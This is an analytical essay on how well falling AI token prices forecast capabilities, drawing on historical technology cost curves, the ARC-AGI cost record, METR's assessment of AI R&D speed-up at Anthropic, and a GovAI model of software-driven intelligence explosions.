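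Cheap DNA sequencing eventually led to a blood test for Down's syndrome in pregnancy, better matching of some cancer drugs to tumours, and diagnoses for people with rare diseases. In a British pilot published in 2021, sequencing found the cause of illness for about a quarter of rare-disease patients. But sequencing has produced far fewer cures for common diseases than people expected, because working out what a DNA variant does and testing a drug in thousands of patients remained expensive even after finding the variant became cheap.

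Sequencing is probably the older case most like AI. AI's price record also includes a large change of method, the arrival of reasoning models, and Roodman and Bye's rates already show costs falling more slowly as a capability ages. A commenter on their article, called Mira, expected the price of finished work, including checks and human approval, to fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score, much as medicine lagged behind sequencing. But AI may be able to lower some of those other costs itself, for example by checking its own output, whereas a sequencing machine could not speed up a clinical trial.

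### Microprocessors whose prices stopped moving

Official statistics made the opposite mistake with computer chips, showing little progress while chips were improving quickly. The US Producer Price Index for microprocessors used the matched-model method, which follows each product's own price. This worked while Intel, the dominant producer, cut the price of its old chips whenever it released better ones. Intel largely stopped doing that during the 2000s, and the index no longer captured the improvement. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) presents a hedonic index based on measured chip performance, which fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6% for the official index.

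Over those four years, the price of a given level of performance fell about ninefold by their measure but only 1.3-fold by the official one. Microprocessors were about half of US semiconductor shipments, so the gap affected estimates of how fast the industry was innovating. Many people had taken the official figures as a sign of slow innovation, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*.

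Economists had earlier worried that chip prices might overstate progress. Aizcorbe (2005) pointed out in *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* that, because Intel dominated the market, shrinking profit margins might have caused part of the previous decade's steep price declines. A seller with that much market power can make its technology seem to improve faster or slower than it does by changing when it cuts prices.

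AI is very similar to chips in how matched-model indices behave, since Zhu's two indices for AI diverge in the same way. The remedy, a hedonic index, carries over less well because Byrne and colleagues could time how quickly a chip ran standard programs, while a hedonic index for AI relies on test scores that contamination may have inflated. It may therefore introduce a new error while correcting the first.

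### Ride-hailing fares

In January 2015 and January 2016, Uber cut its fares in dozens of American cities. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of its rival Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. He was counting on self-driving cars, but low fares made the idea easier to believe. Investors were paying for part of each trip. Uber's operating loss in 2016 was $3.0 billion on $19.2 billion of customers' spending, so prices would have had to be about 16% higher to cover it.

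Rakuten Intelligence, which tracked customers' receipts, estimated that the average US ride-hailing fare rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021. A shortage of drivers during the pandemic caused part of the increase, so the end of subsidies doesn't explain all of it. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023. In 2025, most households in nearly every large American city still owned a car.

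Uber's low early fares misled people because the driver's time, the main cost of a ride, had not become cheaper. With AI, outsiders can check the underlying cost by running open-weight models on rented chips, and it has clearly fallen. The comparison is also weak because AI companies' losses have come mostly from training. Flat-rate subscriptions for heavy users are closer to Uber's early fares, and a company that ended them would limit the price increase only if customers could easily move to a rival.

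### How well cost trends predict costs

People remember the failures, so a collection of them can't show how often price trends mislead. Nagy and colleagues tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. They used hindcasting, comparing the forecasts each rule would have made in a past year with later data.

The two best-known rules are:

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−m × time)

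Wright's law: cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Under the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year, while under Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. (Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of components on a chip.) Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast slightly better, but the difference was small because production usually grows exponentially, which makes the two rules almost equivalent. They dropped a more complicated rule that combined the two because it fitted past data well but forecast badly. That result is a good reason to distrust AI price regressions that fit many terms to data from few AI models.

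The errors grew with the forecasting horizon. The square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each additional year. For home solar power, this meant forecasts were typically off by a factor of two over 11 years and about five over 21 years.

Wright's law ties prices to cumulative production and Moore's law ties them to time, so their forecasts differ when production growth changes, which may soon matter for AI. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) estimates that solar modules get 23% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. If AI production has grown tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates token demand has, it has doubled about 3.3 times a year, and a 13-fold annual price fall means a 54% fall per doubling. If a chip shortage slowed production growth to 3.4-fold a year, Wright's law would predict that prices fall only about fourfold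 a year, while Moore's law would still predict 13-fold. The calculation is rough because a token, like a television, is not a fixed unit, and because low prices also cause production to grow.

Farmer and Lafond treated cost as a random walk with a trend:

log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + average yearly change + random shock

In this model shocks accumulate, so a forecast starts from the latest price and its errors widen with time. The average squared error, measured in units of one year's typical shock, should be:

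(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

In this formula, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from accumulating shocks, and the τ² term comes from misjudging the trend. A ten-year forecast misses by about 7.7 typical shocks when m is 5 and about 4.3 when m is 16.

They tested their formula for forecast errors on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Squared errors were about twice what the formula predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. After they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

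Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. These figures come from the estimates in *How predictable is technological progress?*:

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Range for a typical year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 23% to 52% fall |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 7% to 56% fall |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 1% to 81% fall |
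| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 5% rise to 22% fall |

The range covers one standard deviation either side of the average. Across all 53 technologies, the size of the yearly shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, both in log points. AI's rate is 2.6 log points a year, which would imply that next year's price typically lands within a factor of seven of the forecast. A curved version fits the data somewhat less well and gives a factor of 2.7, so the price might fall anywhere from 5-fold to 35-fold, around a forecast of 13-fold. Both factors are extrapolated far beyond sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, at 0.84 log points a year. Epoch AI's average also pools many score levels and benchmarks, which should make it steadier than the price of any one capability.

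Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar has held up. Using data ending in 2013, they expected module prices to keep falling about 10% a year and gave a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their method puts the median 2030 price at about 15 cents a watt. Wholesale prices for Chinese modules had already fallen to about 10 cents in 2024, partly because manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss.

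These results make forecasters look better than they should, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no significant fall over the full record. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and whose costs US experts had underestimated by about a factor of three for decades. A forecaster in 1960 wouldn't have known to leave it out. AI has already become cheaper, so it belongs with the 53 that remained, but the exclusion means that the tests provide little evidence about trends that stop for good.

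### When cheaper also meant more capable

All of these tests were about predicting the cost of a known product. They didn't cover what the technology would later be able to do, and their data couldn't have shown it. A forecaster in 2009 could have estimated the price of a solar panel in 2020 without having to predict what the panel would do, because it would still generate electricity.

Transistors are the best example of a cost trend that did predict new abilities. In 1965 Moore extended a few years of data to predict that by 1975 the chips with the lowest cost per component would hold 65,000 components. He also expected cheap chips to lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. The most complex chips of 1975 came close to his number, and all three products followed.

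His method worked because a computer's abilities depended heavily on how many transistors its designer could afford. Engineers already knew how to build computers from transistors, and the obstacle to putting one in a home was mostly price. AI is similar when a model can already do a task, but at a price few buyers would pay. Cheaper tokens help much less with tasks that no model can do, because longer reasoning and more attempts bring diminishing returns.

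## What prices have predicted, and how far ahead

Cost trends in older technologies worked best for predicting the price of something that already existed. AI's price record is short, but long enough to test that kind of forecast and to see how prices behaved while frontier models were improving quickly.

### Waiting for a price

If a task costs C today and the cost falls by a factor f every year, it will cost C ÷ fᵗ after t years. Setting that equal to a target price and taking logarithms gives the wait:

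years to wait = ln(cost now ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(annual factor)

Denain, in his reply to Ord for Epoch AI, imagines a model that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. He puts the fall in the cost of a given capability at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If a customer would pay $500, the cost has to fall 100-fold:

| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $50,000 to $500 |
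|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's hedonic index) | about 9 |
| 5-fold (Denain's slower rate) | 2.9 |
| 10-fold (Denain's faster rate) | 2.0 |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI's later average) | 1.8 |

The waits calculated from the rates for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model differ by about a year at most. Using a whole-market index instead would add six years or more.

These waits assume a constant rate, but Epoch AI's test-score data show the fall in prices slowing from 75-fold a year for a new capability to 4.7-fold a year two years later. With that slowdown, the cost of a task that models have only just learned to do would drop from $50,000 to $500 in 16 to 19 months, depending on how the rate declines between those two points. If models could already do the task two years ago, the same drop would take at least three years.

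A slowing decline can also mean the price never falls below some minimum. The rate of decline shrinks from 4.3 log points a year to 1.5 over the first two years. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion every two years, the total decline would be about 8.4 log points, or 4,400-fold, and the $50,000 task would never cost less than about $11. Nobody has enough data on old capabilities to know whether the decline keeps slowing this way, so forecasts of more than two or three years depend mostly on what the forecaster assumes about the slowdown.

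Checking the work also lengthens the wait. If human review costs $400 for each copy of the interface, the model must do its part for $100, and the wait rises from 2 years to 2.7 if prices fall 10-fold a year. If the review costs $500, no cut in the price of AI will be enough.

The starting cost matters too. If costs fall tenfold a year, overestimating the starting cost tenfold makes the predicted date a year too late. This number can be hard to establish, and in the best-known case ARC Prize changed its figure twice.

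### The ARC-AGI record

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The page now lists the cost as $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. Human solvers charged the foundation about $5 per puzzle.

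OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so the foundation borrowed prices from other models. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens, and its cost depended on which model's price the foundation applied:

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle | Forecast date for $5, at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | July 2025 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro's price) | $600 | $200 | May 2026 |
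| December 2025 (o3-pro's price) | $80 | $26 | August 2025 |

The $60 price follows from the $6,677 total for 400 public puzzles, which Willison (2024) copied down at the time in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* records the $200 estimate. The forecast date moved by ten months and then back, although the run itself never changed. The foundation's table still uses the $600 price in one row, for the smaller run on the public puzzles.

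The foundation kept testing newer models on the private puzzles. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% at $1.47 per puzzle, so the price of a 75.7% score had fallen below the human price within eleven months. A forecast that started at $26 and assumed a 13-fold price drop each year would have predicted this at most three months too early, which is good for such a simple forecast.

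For the 87.5% score, the formula predicted much too slow a fall in cost. At 13-fold a year, the cost per puzzle would take 2.7 years to fall from $4,560 to $5, which would be in August 2027. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times cheaper than the o3 run a year earlier. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents. Even at the 75-fold rate for new capabilities, the cost would not have reached $5 until mid-2026.

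The likely reason is that o3 got the higher score by using about 170 times as many tokens, which raised it by only 0.81 logits, or 0.36 logits for each tenfold increase in spending. Gundlach and colleagues found larger gains per tenfold increase on GPQA Diamond (0.57) and AIME (1.50). Because o3 gained so little, a model only 0.81 logits better at the smaller budget could match the $4,560 run for less than a hundredth of the money. A score that a company reaches by spending heavily should therefore become cheap unusually fast, and a forecaster can see this in advance by comparing a model's results at two budgets.

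ARC-AGI-1 is also a favourable case for falling costs. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and a combination of cheap programs from a public contest could already score 81% on a private set. The test was prominent, so other developers had reason to work on it. A capability that nobody is competing to demonstrate would probably get cheaper more slowly.

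ARC Prize made its own forecast from the price, telling readers to expect costs to improve quite dramatically and to plan for these abilities to compete with human work fairly soon. The forecast was right, although buyers first had to wait for a product. According to The Decoder, the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, because it was not the version OpenAI had demonstrated.

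### Paying to see ahead

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a problem for anyone preparing for new AI capabilities. Evaluating the newest models is getting more expensive, even though the same performance soon becomes cheap.

The waiting-time formula turns this into a rough forecasting method. A tester who spends 100 times the normal budget on a task sees roughly what the normal budget will buy in 1.8 years if prices fall 13-fold a year. For a capability that has only just appeared, the wait is 16 to 19 months. The December 2024 test fits this reasonably well. Its larger run cost about 170 times as much as the smaller one, and within a year a model matched the larger run's score for less than the smaller run's price.

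The method works only for abilities that a current model can reach with more spending. When Cheng and colleagues let an untrained model try BoxNet puzzles up to 1,024 times, it still fell short of the trained one, so a large budget would not have predicted the gain from training. The same limit applies to harder tests. The foundation expected o3 to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the first test, even at high spending, and the released version scored below 3% at ordinary settings.

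### A flat index during fast progress

Prices can forecast the next frontier only if they move before capability does, and early 2026 is a good test. Zhu's hedonic index, which tracks token prices at equal capability, stopped falling then. Zhu reports that its seven monthly changes from January to July 2026 sum to a rise of 0.05 log points, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. At its average rate over the full study period, the index would have fallen by 0.30 log points in those months.

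Capability kept rising. METR's time horizon estimate rose from about six and a half hours for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic then released Fable 5 and Opus 5, which took first place on Artificial Analysis' index in June and July.

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from inside one company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period, but would not have been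 surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analysed. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

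*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current speed-up. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gain on messier work could be smaller.

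The index stayed flat during months three to nine of the faster period, so reading it as a sign of slowing progress would have been wrong. The large price cuts came at the end of July and in September. If prices followed capability at all in this episode, they lagged it by most of a year.

Part of the reason is that a hedonic index allows better models to cost more. If Zhu's capability estimates are accurate, a new model that is 0.7 standard deviations more capable can cost twice the usual price without changing the index. A flat index can therefore mean either that nothing new arrived or that the frontier advanced, with much better models at much higher prices.

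Half of the index's total fall came in two months, so several months in a row with little change are normal. Chip shortages may have kept prices up as well.

Revenue did slightly better as an indicator. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold annualised in early 2026. That matches the timing of METR's estimate, but revenue is a coincident indicator at best. Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed sharply in the third quarter, while METR was still finding rapid progress at the company.

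### Models without prices

Part of METR's evidence concerned models that Anthropic hadn't released, which had no prices and so couldn't appear in any price series. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. July was the last month of Zhu's flat period.

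The companies also have reasons to keep this information private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

High launch prices have a mixed record as a sign that a model can do something new. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. According to Data Phoenix, it scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, the same as o3-mini, which sold for a small fraction of that price. The very expensive o1-pro scored an estimated 1%. GPT-4.5 and o1-pro cost a lot because they used a lot of computing, which had little to do with the ability this test measures.

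Fable 5 is a better example of a high launch price matching high ability, since it was both expensive and the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, but Opus 5 beat it a month later at half the list price. Fable 5's price also couldn't have been used to predict its score, because the two came out together. A high price is more useful as a sign that a cheaper model with the same ability is probably coming.

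Tracking the price of a fixed level of performance also requires a test on which models' scores still vary. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report, based on METR's evaluations, that public models are getting harder to measure as they improve. Once the best models score near the top of a benchmark, its price series covers only older abilities.

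### Tadepalli's two conditions

Prices may be more useful as a measure of efficiency progress. If AI systems do AI research, better systems could speed up the making of still better ones, and whether this loop can sustain itself depends partly on how fast AI gets cheaper to run. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's estimate as a sign that the loop is already strong, and says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

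Tadepalli (2026) modelled this question at GovAI, a research organisation, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He defines a software-driven intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Ideas get harder to find, so each round of progress needs more research than the last, and AI has to supply the extra research.

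AI can do so by taking over a larger share of research tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, or by getting more work out of each chip on tasks it has already taken over, which he calls efficiency. His two conditions are that:

- each doubling of total research effort must more than double the AI research work that the same chips can do;
- each doubling of total research effort must also more than double the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research output.

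Efficiency and capability must both improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, however cheap the other tasks are. If only capability improves, the same chips have to handle more tasks, so each task gets less computing.

The conditions reduce to ratios of growth rates, in log points a year:

efficiency return = efficiency growth ÷ research effort growth = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

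capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

An explosion needs both returns to be above 1. The 0.86 is staff growth at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. In the second ratio, 1.93 is the growth of METR's time horizon, 0.46 is the share of that growth due to software, and 1.31 describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. At 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. The 0.39 reflects how poorly a surplus of one kind of research work makes up for a shortage of another.

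So capability passes easily and efficiency only just. The inputs are uncertain, and Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them from ranges that cover the published estimates:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more weight on the sources of the uncertainty. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

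### Can public prices supply the number?

Half the weight in the 0.92 figure is on Gundlach and colleagues' price-based estimate that software made open-weight models 3.22 times cheaper a year on GPQA Diamond, or 1.17 log points. The other half is on three estimates of how fast the computing needed for training has fallen: 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 log points a year. An explosion in the baseline case requires a price-based estimate of at least 2.9-fold a year, slightly below the 3.22 estimated.

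The same formula gives very different answers with other price series:

| Price series in place of Tadepalli's | Yearly gain after removing hardware | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value open models on GPQA Diamond (his choice) | 3.2-fold | 1.07 |
| All open models on GPQA Diamond | 0.85-fold | 0.29 |
| All open models on AIME | 1.9-fold | 0.76 |
| Zhu's hedonic index | 1.1-fold | 0.45 |
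| Epoch AI's average for a fixed score | 8.7-fold | 1.65 |

Some of these series are plainly worse choices than others. Zhu's index ignores how many tokens a model uses, and the series for all open models include many models that nobody would pick for research. Epoch AI's average includes changes in margins and the effects of distillation, which lowers inference costs partly by using more training compute. That can't continue for long on a fixed stock of chips. Still, no public series is clearly the right one, and whether the condition holds depends on which one is used.

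Better price data would be of limited help, because the model depends on the efficiency of the systems that companies use for their own research. Those companies know how much computing each task takes, while outsiders see only a list price that includes an unknown margin. Epoch AI's measure of serving capacity, which rises 1.8-fold a year per unit of raw computing, avoids the problem of margins. But it tracks chips and serving software, and captures little of the gain from models that need fewer tokens or parameters to do the same work. The most useful number would be the amount of computing a company's best internal model needs for a fixed set of research tasks, measured every few months.

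Tadepalli's analysis has two other gaps, both unrelated to prices. He counts the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing for their experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs in METR's NanoGPT test. He also measures research effort by staff numbers, which is reasonable if AI did little of the research during the years he studied. If METR is right that AI now causes most of Anthropic's speed-up, staff numbers understate recent research effort, and dividing 2026 prices by 2026 headcounts would overstate the returns.

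### How many agents the chips could run

Epoch AI has tried to estimate the worldwide stock of chips, which Tadepalli's model treats as fixed. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, because this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts the shipments into a number of current Nvidia chips and multiplies by how many agents each chip could run at once. An agent here means one session of a coding model, or something similar, that runs continuously.

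An agent running 168 hours a week works 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so Epoch AI's 33 to 171 million frontier agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. This comparison covers only hours worked. Delays in building data centers could push the date back.

Estimating revenue from agents requires assuming a price. Li and Bye assume that a fifth of the computing serves paying customers at current prices, which gives $2.6 to $5.3 trillion of revenue a year. If the leading companies' revenue kept growing fivefold, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Duane McMullen objected in a comment on the article that prices have been halving every quarter. If the price of the same work fell 47% a quarter for the five quarters to the end of 2027, that work would bring in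 $110 to $220 billion instead. Sellers would probably use the chips to run newer models at higher prices, so the true figure should lie in between, but that range is too wide to predict revenue well.

The choice of model changes the number of agents even more than the chip supply. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 11 to 58 times as many as on frontier models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats that figure as an upper bound. Whether it is relevant depends on how much paid work a cheap open model can do without someone having to redo it.
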